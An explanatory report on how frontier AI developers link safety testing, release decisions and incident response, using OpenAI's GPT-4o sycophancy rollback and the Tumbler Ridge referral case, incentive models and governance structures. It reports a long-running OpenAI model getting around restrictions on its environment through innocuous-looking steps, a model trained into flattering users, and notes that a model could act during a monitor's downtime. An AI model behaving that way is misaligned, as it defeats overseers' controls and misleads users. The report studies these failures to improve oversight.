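# How AI developers join safety testing, release decisions and incident response

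## What are the three functions, and how did they come to be separate?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They do three kinds of safety work on each model. In safety evaluation, staff test whether the model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly, and whether its safeguards hold. Deployment means making the model available to the company's own staff (internal deployment) or to customers and the public (external deployment). Incident response starts when a model has caused harm or nearly done so, and covers detecting the event, containing it, finding the cause and learning from it. A separate team usually does each kind of work, with its own playbooks, which are written procedures for who does what and when.

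Incidents are becoming more common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 the year before, though the database covers all kinds of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises expecting some incidents from frontier models even with safeguards in place.

### One model, from training to a reported fault

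OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out the steps for testing a new model. Evaluators first run automated tests as a proxy for a dangerous ability, such as running a cyberattack without human help. If a score passes a preset level, they seek more evidence from red-teamers (experts who attack the model to find its weaknesses) and outside testers. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways of drawing abilities out of the same model. The evaluators hand over a judgment on whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, with a supporting report. In late 2025, OpenAI's Safety Systems organisation did this work. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a vacancy there for a head of preparedness, who would develop threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to harm), run capability evaluations and set risk thresholds.

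Evaluators need the people handling deployment to give them the version of the model that will ship and tell them which tools and users it will have. The tested version can differ from the released one. In its answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, Google DeepMind acknowledged very minor further training between the Gemini 3.1 Pro it tested and the one it released. Evaluators also need a record from incident responders of how earlier models failed in use.

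Staff may get access to the model before safety testing is over. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their safety tests after broad internal deployment, the stage when many teams in the company have the model for normal use.

For the public release, product staff prepare the launch and senior leaders approve it. OpenAI's rule is not to release a model with too much remaining risk unless further safeguards reduce that risk. The deployment decision therefore includes conditions on who gets access, which tools are available, and what filters and usage limits apply. The company also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The people who decide need test results early enough to change the plan, and they need the responders to tell them how fast the company could withdraw the model.

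Suppose a customer then complains, perhaps through a support ticket, that the model has done something harmful. The report could also have come from automated monitoring, an employee, a regulator or a journalist. Under OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and alert the right teams, who contain the harm and look for the root cause. According to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a company can block particular users, cap the rate of use, remove features, prohibit certain uses or shut the model down.

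Responders depend on evaluators to reproduce the fault and judge whether it is worse than the tests predicted. They depend on deployment staff for the means to act, which work only while the company controls access to the model. The company loses that control once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers to reserve, in customers' contracts, the right to restrict service.

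Incident response can also cover a developer's internal use of models. Immediately after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters that used frontier models and could execute code.

### Where the work came from

Evaluation grew out of research. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their technical safety teams, Anthropic listed its frontier red team alongside its interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models. It linked all of these teams to its "origin as a safety research lab".

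Release practice came from product management, and developers still rely on its tools, such as A/B tests. In these tests, a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. This is a good way to learn whether people like a product, but a poor test of whether it is safe for them.

Incident response draws on both cybersecurity and content moderation, the policing of what users do on a platform. O'Brien and colleagues took their four stages (preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up) from cybersecurity, and proposed the security operations centre, the round-the-clock team that guards an organisation's systems, as a template. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes the field as nascent and matches the steps in recent proposals to the incident cycle of NIST, the US standards agency. OpenAI still has separate incident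 plans for cybersecurity and AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) catalogues what companies publish about incidents, much of which resembles content moderation reporting. Anthropic counts banned accounts and appeals, while Meta publishes quarterly "integrity" reports on its platforms but none on its frontier models.

An evaluator's work ends with a report on a model, a product manager's with a launch, and a moderator's with a closed case. The older versions of these jobs didn't require anyone to pass the result along. The consequence, as O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023, was that researchers had written a good deal about testing models before release but very little about what a company should do when a released model misbehaves.

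### The loop that should connect them

Developers should use test results to set the conditions of a model's release. They should then use those conditions to decide what to monitor, since a model that is safe only within certain limits may stop being safe when the limits change. Incidents reveal what the tests missed, so developers should use them to revise the tests.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that connected testing, release decisions and incident response. The company had given some staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model got around restrictions on its working environment in ways that existing tests had not captured, sometimes through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks,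 and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. Before restoring limited access, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be low in severity.

Replaying known failures is a fairly easy test, however, and it cannot show how the safeguards would cope with new kinds of failure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related objection in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. He argues that the method can work if developers use each incident to find the underlying problem, but a company that only patches individual cases is creating problems for later.

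A poor connection between these functions had already caused problems at OpenAI a year earlier. In spring 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company had people researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the results of the existing tests looked good and users in the trial liked the update, so OpenAI launched it.

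OpenAI responded quickly. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), staff changed the model's system prompt late on a Sunday night and began a full rollback on the Monday. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports, committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch. Two groups inside the company had relevant knowledge beforehand, but neither had a recognised way to make it a condition of release.

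Failures in the link from release conditions to monitoring can be harder to notice. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that, after a long safe period, lets customers send more prompts per hour without changing the model. The higher limit makes it practical to run the model as an autonomous agent, misuse follows, and the company hears about it from investigative journalists. Few developers have promised to look for such unexpected risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies, and nine got 10% or less for monitoring released models for novel risks. The scores measure written commitments, so some companies may do more than they have promised.

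### Responsibility, accountability and oversight

People often use these words as synonyms, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

Responsibility is the duty to do a piece of work. A head of preparedness who runs the evaluations is responsible for them, and can share the job with a large team. Accountability is the duty to answer for the outcome to someone who is entitled to ask and can act on the answer. It works best when one named person holds it, no matter who did the work. Anthropic came close to this with its 2025 policy, which required a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to ensure that the company designed and carried out the whole policy effectively. Stelling and colleagues found no other company that documented such a post in detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero.

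Oversight is checking by people who neither do the work nor manage it, and who can demand changes. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee oversees safety decisions for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, according to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) on OpenAI's restructuring by the campaign group Not For Private Gain.

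A board of directors sits at the top of an organisation. It typically appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves the largest decisions, and asks for an account of the rest. Directors meet occasionally and do not run tests or handle support tickets. They can contribute to safety by insisting that someone be accountable for it, listening to people other than the chief executive, and refusing to approve decisions.

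### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards and decisions they require. The number of companies with one more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The core is usually an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has reached a given level of ability, the company must have a given safeguard working, and otherwise it should hold back the model or stop developing it. Stelling and colleagues look for four components in a good framework: identifying risks, analysing them against a limit the company is willing to accept, treating them with safeguards, and deciding who does what and who verifies it (governance).

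Frontier AI safety policies cover incident response only briefly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine recurring elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development, but incident response is not one of them. It appears under accountability, in Anthropic's promise to write and rehearse procedures for pausing training and for handling severe jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and security incidents involving model weights.

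One good reason is that safety engineers generally prefer designing a hazard out to cleaning up after it, as O'Brien and colleagues note. Another is that some of the harms that worry developers would be irreversible. A less flattering reason, given in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), is that the benefits of preparing for failure spread across society, while the burden falls on whoever must slow down, narrow a release or pay for standby capacity. Precise public triggers also leave a company less flexibility.

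Mengesha writes mainly about coordination between companies and governments, where the argument is strongest. It is weaker within a single company, because a botched response damages the company's own business. History probably explains more of the gap. METR, an organisation that specialises in evaluation, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and the people who wrote them focused on the part of the problem they knew best. Scholars have been similarly selective. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) covers every stage from planning to mitigation but leaves out monitoring and reporting to keep the review manageable.

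A company with a thin published policy may still be prepared for an emergency. In a Future of Life Institute survey, Z.ai, a Chinese developer with no published framework, reported having every listed element of emergency response, including a tested global rollback, a live drill in the past year, and a plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock roster. OpenAI described rollback tools, escalation thresholds and on-call rotations, and Anthropic pointed to its own documents. But a survey answer is weak evidence of a drill that no outsider watched, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls current practice "fragmented and sometimes improvised". It recommends standard playbooks, with exercises that would settle, among other things, who has the authority to decide.

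### Response, reporting and sharing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that writers on AI incidents often treat as one. In incident response, the affected developer leads the real-time work of containing an event and recovering from it. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a defined threshold, and is usually required by law. Information sharing is continuous and voluntary among developers, researchers and governments, and needs no triggering event. OpenAI was responding to an incident when it paused its long-running model, and sharing information when it published the lessons for other developers. Any notice to a regulator would have been incident reporting.

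The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that if companies had to report every anomaly, important reports would be lost among the rest, and companies would share less with one another for fear of triggering a legal duty. The argument has some merit, but the forum's members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies that reporting duties would bind, and voluntary sharing lets the company that had the near miss choose who hears of it.

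Sharing information can still extend the loop beyond one firm. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, the forum's members exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and may use it to improve their own evaluations and response plans. The forum makes a stronger case when it warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond, since a company can file its notice on time and still have nobody on call with the authority to take the model down.

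## Why do safety and deployment teams want different things?

Teams at a frontier developer can disagree about when to release a model even if everyone there wants it to be safe and useful. Their managers judge them on different results, and the teams see different evidence and work at different speeds.

Deployment staff get quick and plentiful feedback. In the year after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company looks at in its A/B tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The results arrive within days, but most come from ordinary users having ordinary conversations, so they reveal little about the few people the model might harm.

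Evaluators look for the exceptions, and their successes are hard to see. If a release goes well after an extra week of testing, the delay is obvious, but nobody can tell whether the testing prevented a disaster or achieved nothing. Their results may also have little effect on release decisions. At the time of the GPT-4o update, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods with confidence) mainly to track progress.

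Incident responders handle individual cases within hours, and many of those cases are alarming. Someone who has spent the morning reading threats of violence will see the model as more dangerous than a colleague who has been reading satisfaction scores does, though both are right about the conversations they have seen.

### What a week's delay is worth

As an invented example, suppose a company is deciding whether to delay a release by a week for more testing. The delay would cost $20 million in lost sales. Releasing now carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost $5 billion, so the expected loss (the chance multiplied by the cost) is $50 million. Another week of work would halve the chance, reducing the expected loss to $25 million. The company should wait, because the $25 million reduction in expected loss is more than the $20 million in lost sales.

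If the decision belonged to a deployment team whose budget and bonuses would absorb only a tenth of any accident loss, a week's work would reduce the team's expected loss from 5 to 2.5. The team would still bear the full delay cost of 20, so it would launch. A safety team that bears none of the delay cost would correctly wait, but only by luck. It would also wait if the week cut the chance of an accident from 1% to just 0.99%, which would reduce the expected loss by 0.5 at a cost of 20.

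| Who decides | Cost of waiting | Gain from waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company as a whole | 20 | 25 | Wait |
| A deployment team that bears a tenth of the loss | 20 | 2.5 | Launch |
| A safety team that bears no cost of delay | 0 | 25 | Wait |
| The same safety team, when the week barely helps | 0 | 0.5 | Wait |

A small change to the deployment team's bonuses wouldn't fix this, because the team would choose to wait only if it bore more than 80% of the loss. The safety team never has a reason to stop testing, so it would ask for a second week and then a third. If the second week halved the remaining risk again, the company would gain 12.5 but give up another 20, so it should release after the first week.

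The right answer also depends on the initial chance of an accident, which nobody knows precisely. At these costs, the week is worthwhile only if that chance is above 0.8%. If it is 0.7%, the gain is 17.5, which is less than the week costs, and the company should launch. No test of a new model can distinguish 0.7% from 1%. Each team can therefore sincerely prefer the estimate that suits it, so a conflict of incentives can look like a disagreement about evidence.

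In practice, people on both teams have mixed motives. A product manager might lose their job after a disaster, safety staff may own shares in the company, and both may care about strangers. These factors weaken the pressures on each team, but probably don't reverse them.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophantic update it released in April 2025. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out within days of the launch, the company blamed its training methods, which had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. It did not disclose until the second account, on 2 May, that it had launched the update despite doubts from some of its own testers.

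The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model for the kind of answer users give a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update had done well in both the user trial and the offline tests, which staff run on fixed sets of questions. The doubts came from experienced model designers, who talk at length with each candidate model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". But they were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not identify the problem as sycophancy.

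The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please people will do well on a test of whether it pleases them. The designers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval or on a list of faults drawn up in advance.

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision. Its account uses "we" throughout, so outsiders cannot tell who weighed the testers' doubts against the ratings, or whether the testers could have raised their concerns with anyone more senior.

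Staff completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday saw that the model was misbehaving. That night they removed much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. The full rollback then took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid introducing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many people.

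OpenAI's new release rules add a sycophancy test and require someone to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. The company also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence, even when the A/B results look good. It planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and it promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. The rule on qualitative evidence matters most, because it would have allowed the testers' unease to stop the April update. OpenAI did not say how much unease is enough to block a launch, or who decides.

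Incentives explain only part of this case. Nothing in either account suggests that product staff knowingly traded safety for growth, and the lack of a sycophancy test explains much of what happened. But OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had not made release depend on it. When the evidence conflicted, the company also favored the kind that deployment teams produce and know how to interpret.

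### The account that OpenAI did not report

In a second case at OpenAI, in June 2025, an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of someone who had been describing gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026), which drew on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, based on a later *Journal* investigation, reports that some of them read the messages as a sign of real violence to come and wanted to tell the police. The company's leaders decided against contacting the police, and OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself.

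An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's threshold for calling the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", The Decoder reported. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, gave the same explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning (O'Leary, 2026). A threat that staff found credible could still fall short of the threshold if nothing suggested that the person would act soon.

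Staff also disagreed about the threshold in other cases. Mint describes a summer 2025 meeting where people from investigations, operations, product policy and legal went through about ten cases to settle the criteria. The investigators wanted to report far more users than the 15 to 30 the company typically reported each year. The legal team argued for more privacy, and the company has pointed out that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. One case concerned a Texas teenager who had role-played shooting classmates and uploaded a map of the school. Leaders chose not to report the teenager, who has committed no violence since, as far as employees know.

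In this dispute the drawback of caution was false alarms, whereas in a launch decision it is delay. Investigators read the threats and would have to live with having ignored a real one. Lawyers have to consider the hundreds of millions of users who expect privacy, and the family that gets a police visit over a piece of fiction. Presumably most people who write violent fantasies never act on them, so a lower threshold would send the police to more harmless people as well as to some dangerous ones. A company that considers only missed threats or only false alarms will set the threshold in the wrong place.

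OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about who made the decision. In September 2026, 30 people who were at the school shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their central allegation is that the investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but was overruled by the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the decision, and denied that public relations had played any part. On 3 December a federal judge ordered OpenAI to release the attacker's chat logs with narrow redactions (CityNews, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). The logs should help outsiders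 judge how serious the warning signs were, but they won't show whether one team overruled another.

Kwon also said that the investigators and the legal department both report to him. If that was true in June 2025, the two sides of the argument already had a common boss. A common boss can settle a dispute, but the outcome still depends on what that person is held responsible for.

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had changed its criteria "several months ago" with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Staff can now refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a method or a time, and O'Leary said they would refer the attacker's account if they found it today. Global News asked exactly when the company had made the change but got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI loosened the criteria before the attack, it could have rechecked the accounts it had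 recently banned. O'Leary did not say whether anyone did.

The attacker had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name. The company promised to get better at catching banned users who return, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violence. *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the current procedure. Trained reviewers look at each flagged conversation in context and pass the most serious cases to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI still notifies the police only when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk. The wording of that threshold has barely changed, but what staff are allowed to count as meeting it has.

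That seems to have made a large difference. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). If that figure counts the same thing as the earlier 15 to 30 a year, the rate has risen at least 25-fold. But OpenAI published no baseline, and a count of referrals does not show how many were justified. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The report would be much more useful if it included what the police found.

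Reviewers in June 2025 could also have asked whether ChatGPT's responses to the attacker were a problem. The judge who unsealed the logs called those responses "a central issue" in the lawsuits. O'Leary says reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to involve the police, but does not mention anyone passing the conversations to the people who test the model. Banning a user closes a moderator's case but does not change how the model answers other people.

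### Who pays for being ready?

Companies could avoid some of these failures by spending more on incident response, including more investigators, on-call staff, rehearsals and better tools for withdrawing a model. The mismatch Mengesha describes between concentrated costs and diffuse benefits can discourage this spending even inside one company.

In a second invented example, a round-the-clock response team would cost 10 a year and save each of five departments 3 a year by preventing trouble. The company would save 15 for the 10 it spends, but no department would pay 10 to save 3. If one department has to pay for the whole team, its head will have a good reason to cut it in the next budget.

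Much of the benefit also goes to people outside the company. Mengesha points out that firms profit from speed and market share, while society benefits from being able to absorb shocks. A company can therefore have the same conflict with the public that the deployment team had with the company. Suppose an accident costs 5,000, of which the developer bears only 2,500 in lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the rest. The developer's gain from a week's delay falls to 12.5, so it would launch even if its managers had aligned every team's incentives perfectly.

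Preparedness is also hard to keep up. Mengesha argues that warning systems decay into periodic check-ins without constant staffing and good data. False alarms make a warning system less credible and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. As a system gets worse, it seems less worth paying for.

A single company can correct its own neglect of readiness, because a chief executive who sees that a response team is worth 15 and costs 10 can fund it centrally. Nobody has that power over a whole industry, so Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans in advance, stating what they would do if particular events occurred. They might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when the conditions in their plans were met. The bonds would shift some of the losses outsiders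 would otherwise bear onto the company. Mengesha concedes that organisations could file detailed plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out.

Mengesha accepts that prevention still does more than response to reduce the most extreme risks, and asks only where additional effort would do the most good.

The two OpenAI cases roughly fit the theory. The company reversed the GPT-4o update within days, when the fault was annoying its own customers. It was slower to build up police referrals, which mainly protect strangers. But restoring an old version of a model is a technical job that staff can undo, whereas reporting someone to the police means judging a user's intentions from a chat log. Two cases from one company can't show whether OpenAI's incentives or the difficulty of the task explains the difference in speed.

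### Borrowing the error budget

Software companies have long had a milder form of this conflict. Developers want to release changes, but changes often break things, so the engineers who keep a service running prefer fewer of them. Google's site reliability engineers, who do this job, popularised a remedy called the error budget.

The company first chooses a target for how much of the time the service must work, such as 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% is the budget. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, the service may fail for 43.2 minutes. Automatic monitoring tracks the failed minutes. While some of the budget remains, developers can release what they like. Once it is used up, they release only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target.

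This gives both teams a reason to care about the same number. Developers who launch carelessly lose the ability to launch, which they value most. They therefore have a reason to test thoroughly, release to a few users first, and build a fast way to undo mistakes, since a fault they reverse in five minutes uses only five minutes of the budget. The deployment team also has a reason to fund response capacity. The reliability engineers cannot demand perfection, because they agreed to the 43.2 minutes before any particular launch was at stake. They have no grounds for blocking a release while minutes remain.

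An AI developer could use the same method for small faults that happen often, such as crashes, needless refusals or mild flattery. It would need a separate budget for each kind of fault, because flattery doesn't make a model unavailable and so wouldn't count against an availability budget. It would also need to measure each fault. For instance, it could check a random sample of conversations each week and stop updating the model if more than one in 1,000 contained serious flattery.

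Error budgets work much less well for rare catastrophes, partly because there are too few accidents to count. With the 1% chance of an accident per release from the first example, a team has a 61% chance of getting through 50 releases without an accident. A team with half that risk has a 78% chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a team is careful. Under an error budget, either team, if it had no accidents, would have its whole allowance left and be free to take more risks.

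Stopping releases after a catastrophe is also too late to help the people it harmed. Error budgets are suited to failures that are small, reversible and interchangeable, such as minutes of downtime. Deaths are none of these, and a company could not decently allow itself a certain number each month.

Safety incidents are also harder to count impartially than outages. A monitor records an outage automatically, but people have to decide whether strange model behaviour was a serious incident. If reporting a serious incident would stop their colleagues from launching, some will be tempted to call it minor.

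Developers could avoid part of the problem by setting limits on how often their safeguards may fail. Monitoring systems go down, staff miss deadlines for reviewing alerts, and teams postpone tests often enough for these failures to be counted. A 99.9% target for the system that watches a model's actions would allow 43.2 unwatched minutes in 30 days, and a team that exceeded that limit would have to stop releasing until it had fixed the monitor. But those minutes may not be equally dangerous, because an attacker, or a model trying to avoid its monitor, could choose to act during them. For harms it cannot undo, a company has to decide before launch what evidence would stop a release and who can give the order. Separate playbooks for testing, launch and response can easily leave those decisions unmade.

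## What would one accountable structure look like?

Most banks already use some version of the three lines model to decide who should manage a risk, who should challenge that person, and who should check on both. FMSB's *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by an industry body for financial markets, dates the model to the early 2000s and describes its spread after the 2008 financial crisis. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) codified it in 2013 and dropped "defence" from its name in 2020. The IIA's *Statements of Position* have included an updated version since 8 July 2026.

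A frontier developer already does much of the work the model covers. Adopting the model would mostly mean deciding who does that work, who questions it, and whom each reports to.

### The three lines at a frontier developer

The first line is the people who make and sell the product and manage the risks it creates. At a frontier developer, they are the researchers who train models and the teams who release them. A research project's lead manages its risks, a more senior manager covers several projects, and an executive such as the chief technology officer is responsible for them all. A company can split that executive's responsibility between two people, but each may then assume that the other has dealt with a problem. Most testing and incident response belongs in the first line because both are ways of managing risk.

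The second line helps and challenges the first line. Its members are specialists in risk management, law and compliance, usually under a chief risk officer. They write procedures, train staff, advise on difficult questions such as how to test for a dangerous ability, and monitor whether the first line's methods work. Someone belongs to the second line if they advise rather than decide. A lawyer who gives an opinion on a release is therefore in the second line, while a lawyer whose job is to make the release comply with the law is in the first.

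Internal audit is the third line. The IIA defines internal auditors as people who operate independently from management and give assurance on how well governance and risk management work. They report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes release gates, escalation and incident response among the things internal auditors could examine.

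Each line addresses a different weakness. With managers in the first line, every risk should have an owner. A manager who owned the risk of sycophancy at OpenAI, for example, would have had a reason to ask for the missing release test. Specialists in the second line help when the owner lacks expertise or is too keen on a launch. Auditors find written procedures that staff don't follow, and give directors some information that executives haven't selected.

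The three lines model is much less helpful on the order of events. A developer could fill every role and supervise each job well, but still have evaluators, product staff and responders who keep separate records and use the word "severe" differently.

### SaferAI's scheme

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) supply some of the missing connections. Most of the group work at SaferAI, whose researchers later scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. Their scheme centres on an owner for each risk, a board that oversees senior managers' risk decisions, and auditors who are independent enough of the work to resist peer pressure.

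These roles resemble the three lines, but Campos and colleagues also give each owner thresholds for two indicators. A key risk indicator measures danger, such as the model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Together, the thresholds put numbers on the if-then rule at the core of a safety framework. In their fictional example, a model that solves 60% of Cybench requires a particular level of security to keep the chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They acknowledge that developers cannot yet establish such links reliably. Even a rough threshold helps, though, because an owner who set it months earlier has less room to explain away a bad result in the week before a launch.

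The most useful addition for a company with separate teams is a risk register that staff keep up to date and everyone in the company can consult. Campos and colleagues suggest that each entry should name the owner, give the level of risk before and after safeguards, list both kinds of indicator, and set out a plan with deadlines. Evaluators, product staff and responders could then all work from the same entry.

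Campos and colleagues also want a senior executive, often called the chief risk officer, to be accountable for the risk process without owning any of the risks. Otherwise, they argue, short-term pressures such as deadlines are likely to take priority. One person can easily end up with both jobs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both oversaw the 2025 policy and approved training and deployment decisions, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belonged to the first line or the second. An officer with both jobs would have to judge whether their own approvals followed the rules.

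Bad news can also get lost on its way up, because managers at every level have a reason to report success. If each of four layers of managers passes on 70% of the bad news it hears, the executive at the top hears 24% of it. This is a good reason for an escalation path that skips layers.

Developers have adopted little of this, at least in public. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, the median company scored 20% for risk governance. A company that copied the best published practice on every point would have scored 75%, the highest such figure of the four areas assessed. None of the 12 companies had a central risk function that coordinated the whole process. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow governance from banking, aviation or nuclear power straight away, whereas the methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. However, they marked companies against their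 own organisation's scheme, so a low score partly means that a company has arranged things differently.

### Three ways to join the teams

A developer could meet most of these requirements with quite different structures. For example, one executive could run evaluation, release approval and incident response as a single department.

Under a standing committee, each team still has its own head, but a group of senior people makes the decisions. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, describes a four-member board consisting of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a related structure for models that a company uses internally. A team of technical and governance staff would supervise their use and report to a separate board, possibly of outside experts, which would make the final decision.

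Linked teams for evaluation, deployment and response stay separate but share a risk register, a severity scale and an escalation path. One executive makes the release decisions and is accountable to the chief executive and the board for all three teams.

| Design | Speed | Independence | Clarity of blame | Dependence on one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | Fast | Weak | Clear | Very high |
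| Standing committee | Slow | Fairly strong | Poor | Low |
| Linked teams | Fast in an emergency, slower for a release | Fairly strong, if evaluators can reach the board | Clear | Moderate |

These ratings are reasoned guesses, since developers publish too little about their internal decisions for anyone to compare results.

The biggest disadvantage of committees is that they are slow. If a committee meets once a week, a problem that turns up at a random moment waits three and a half days on average. At that pace OpenAI could not have made its same-night fix to GPT-4o. Emergency calls help, but if all five members must join and each has a 90% chance of being reachable within the hour, the call has only a 59% chance of starting on time. Letting any three members decide raises this to 99%, though the decision may depend on which three join. If an executive and two deputies can each act alone,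 the chance that at least one is reachable within the hour is 99.9% on the same assumptions.

Committees also make it hard to blame anyone. *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' report on its inquiry into British banks, describes senior bankers who said that no individual was at fault because everyone had been party to a decision. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects are guilty.

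Single command avoids both problems, but it concentrates mistakes. An executive who is overconfident about a model may accept thin tests, approve the launch and then be slow to believe the first complaint. The evaluators, whose pay and promotion depend on that executive, have little reason to object. (How much the reporting line of a safety team matters in practice is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

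Linked teams look like the best choice for a large developer. It can keep its committee to advise the accountable executive, which preserves the members' range of views without leaving the decision to a group. A company with six safety staff probably can't run three separate teams, and would do better with a single command and an outside reviewer.

### From a test result to an incident

This example follows one model through linked teams at an invented company. Before training begins, the company sets two thresholds for hacking. If the model solves at least 12 of 20 test tasks, the company's filter must block at least 95% of attempts to misuse the model. The risk owner for cyber misuse is a senior manager in the deployment group. Everyone uses the same severity scale, from 1 (a nuisance) to 4 (a catastrophe), and anything rated 3 or higher goes straight to the accountable executive at any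 hour.

On day 1 the model solves 14 tasks. The head of evaluation asks outside red-teamers whether the tasks resemble real attacks, then decides that the model has crossed the threshold. The evaluators enter the score in the risk register and note that they presented each attack whole and did not try splitting any into harmless-looking pieces. Other staff can read the entry but cannot edit it.

The risk owner's staff spend a week building a filter, which blocks 97 of 100 test attacks. The filter seems to pass, but the chief risk officer objects that the sample is too small. A filter that blocks only 94% of attacks in the long run would do at least this well about one time in seven. The chief risk officer wants two more weeks of testing.

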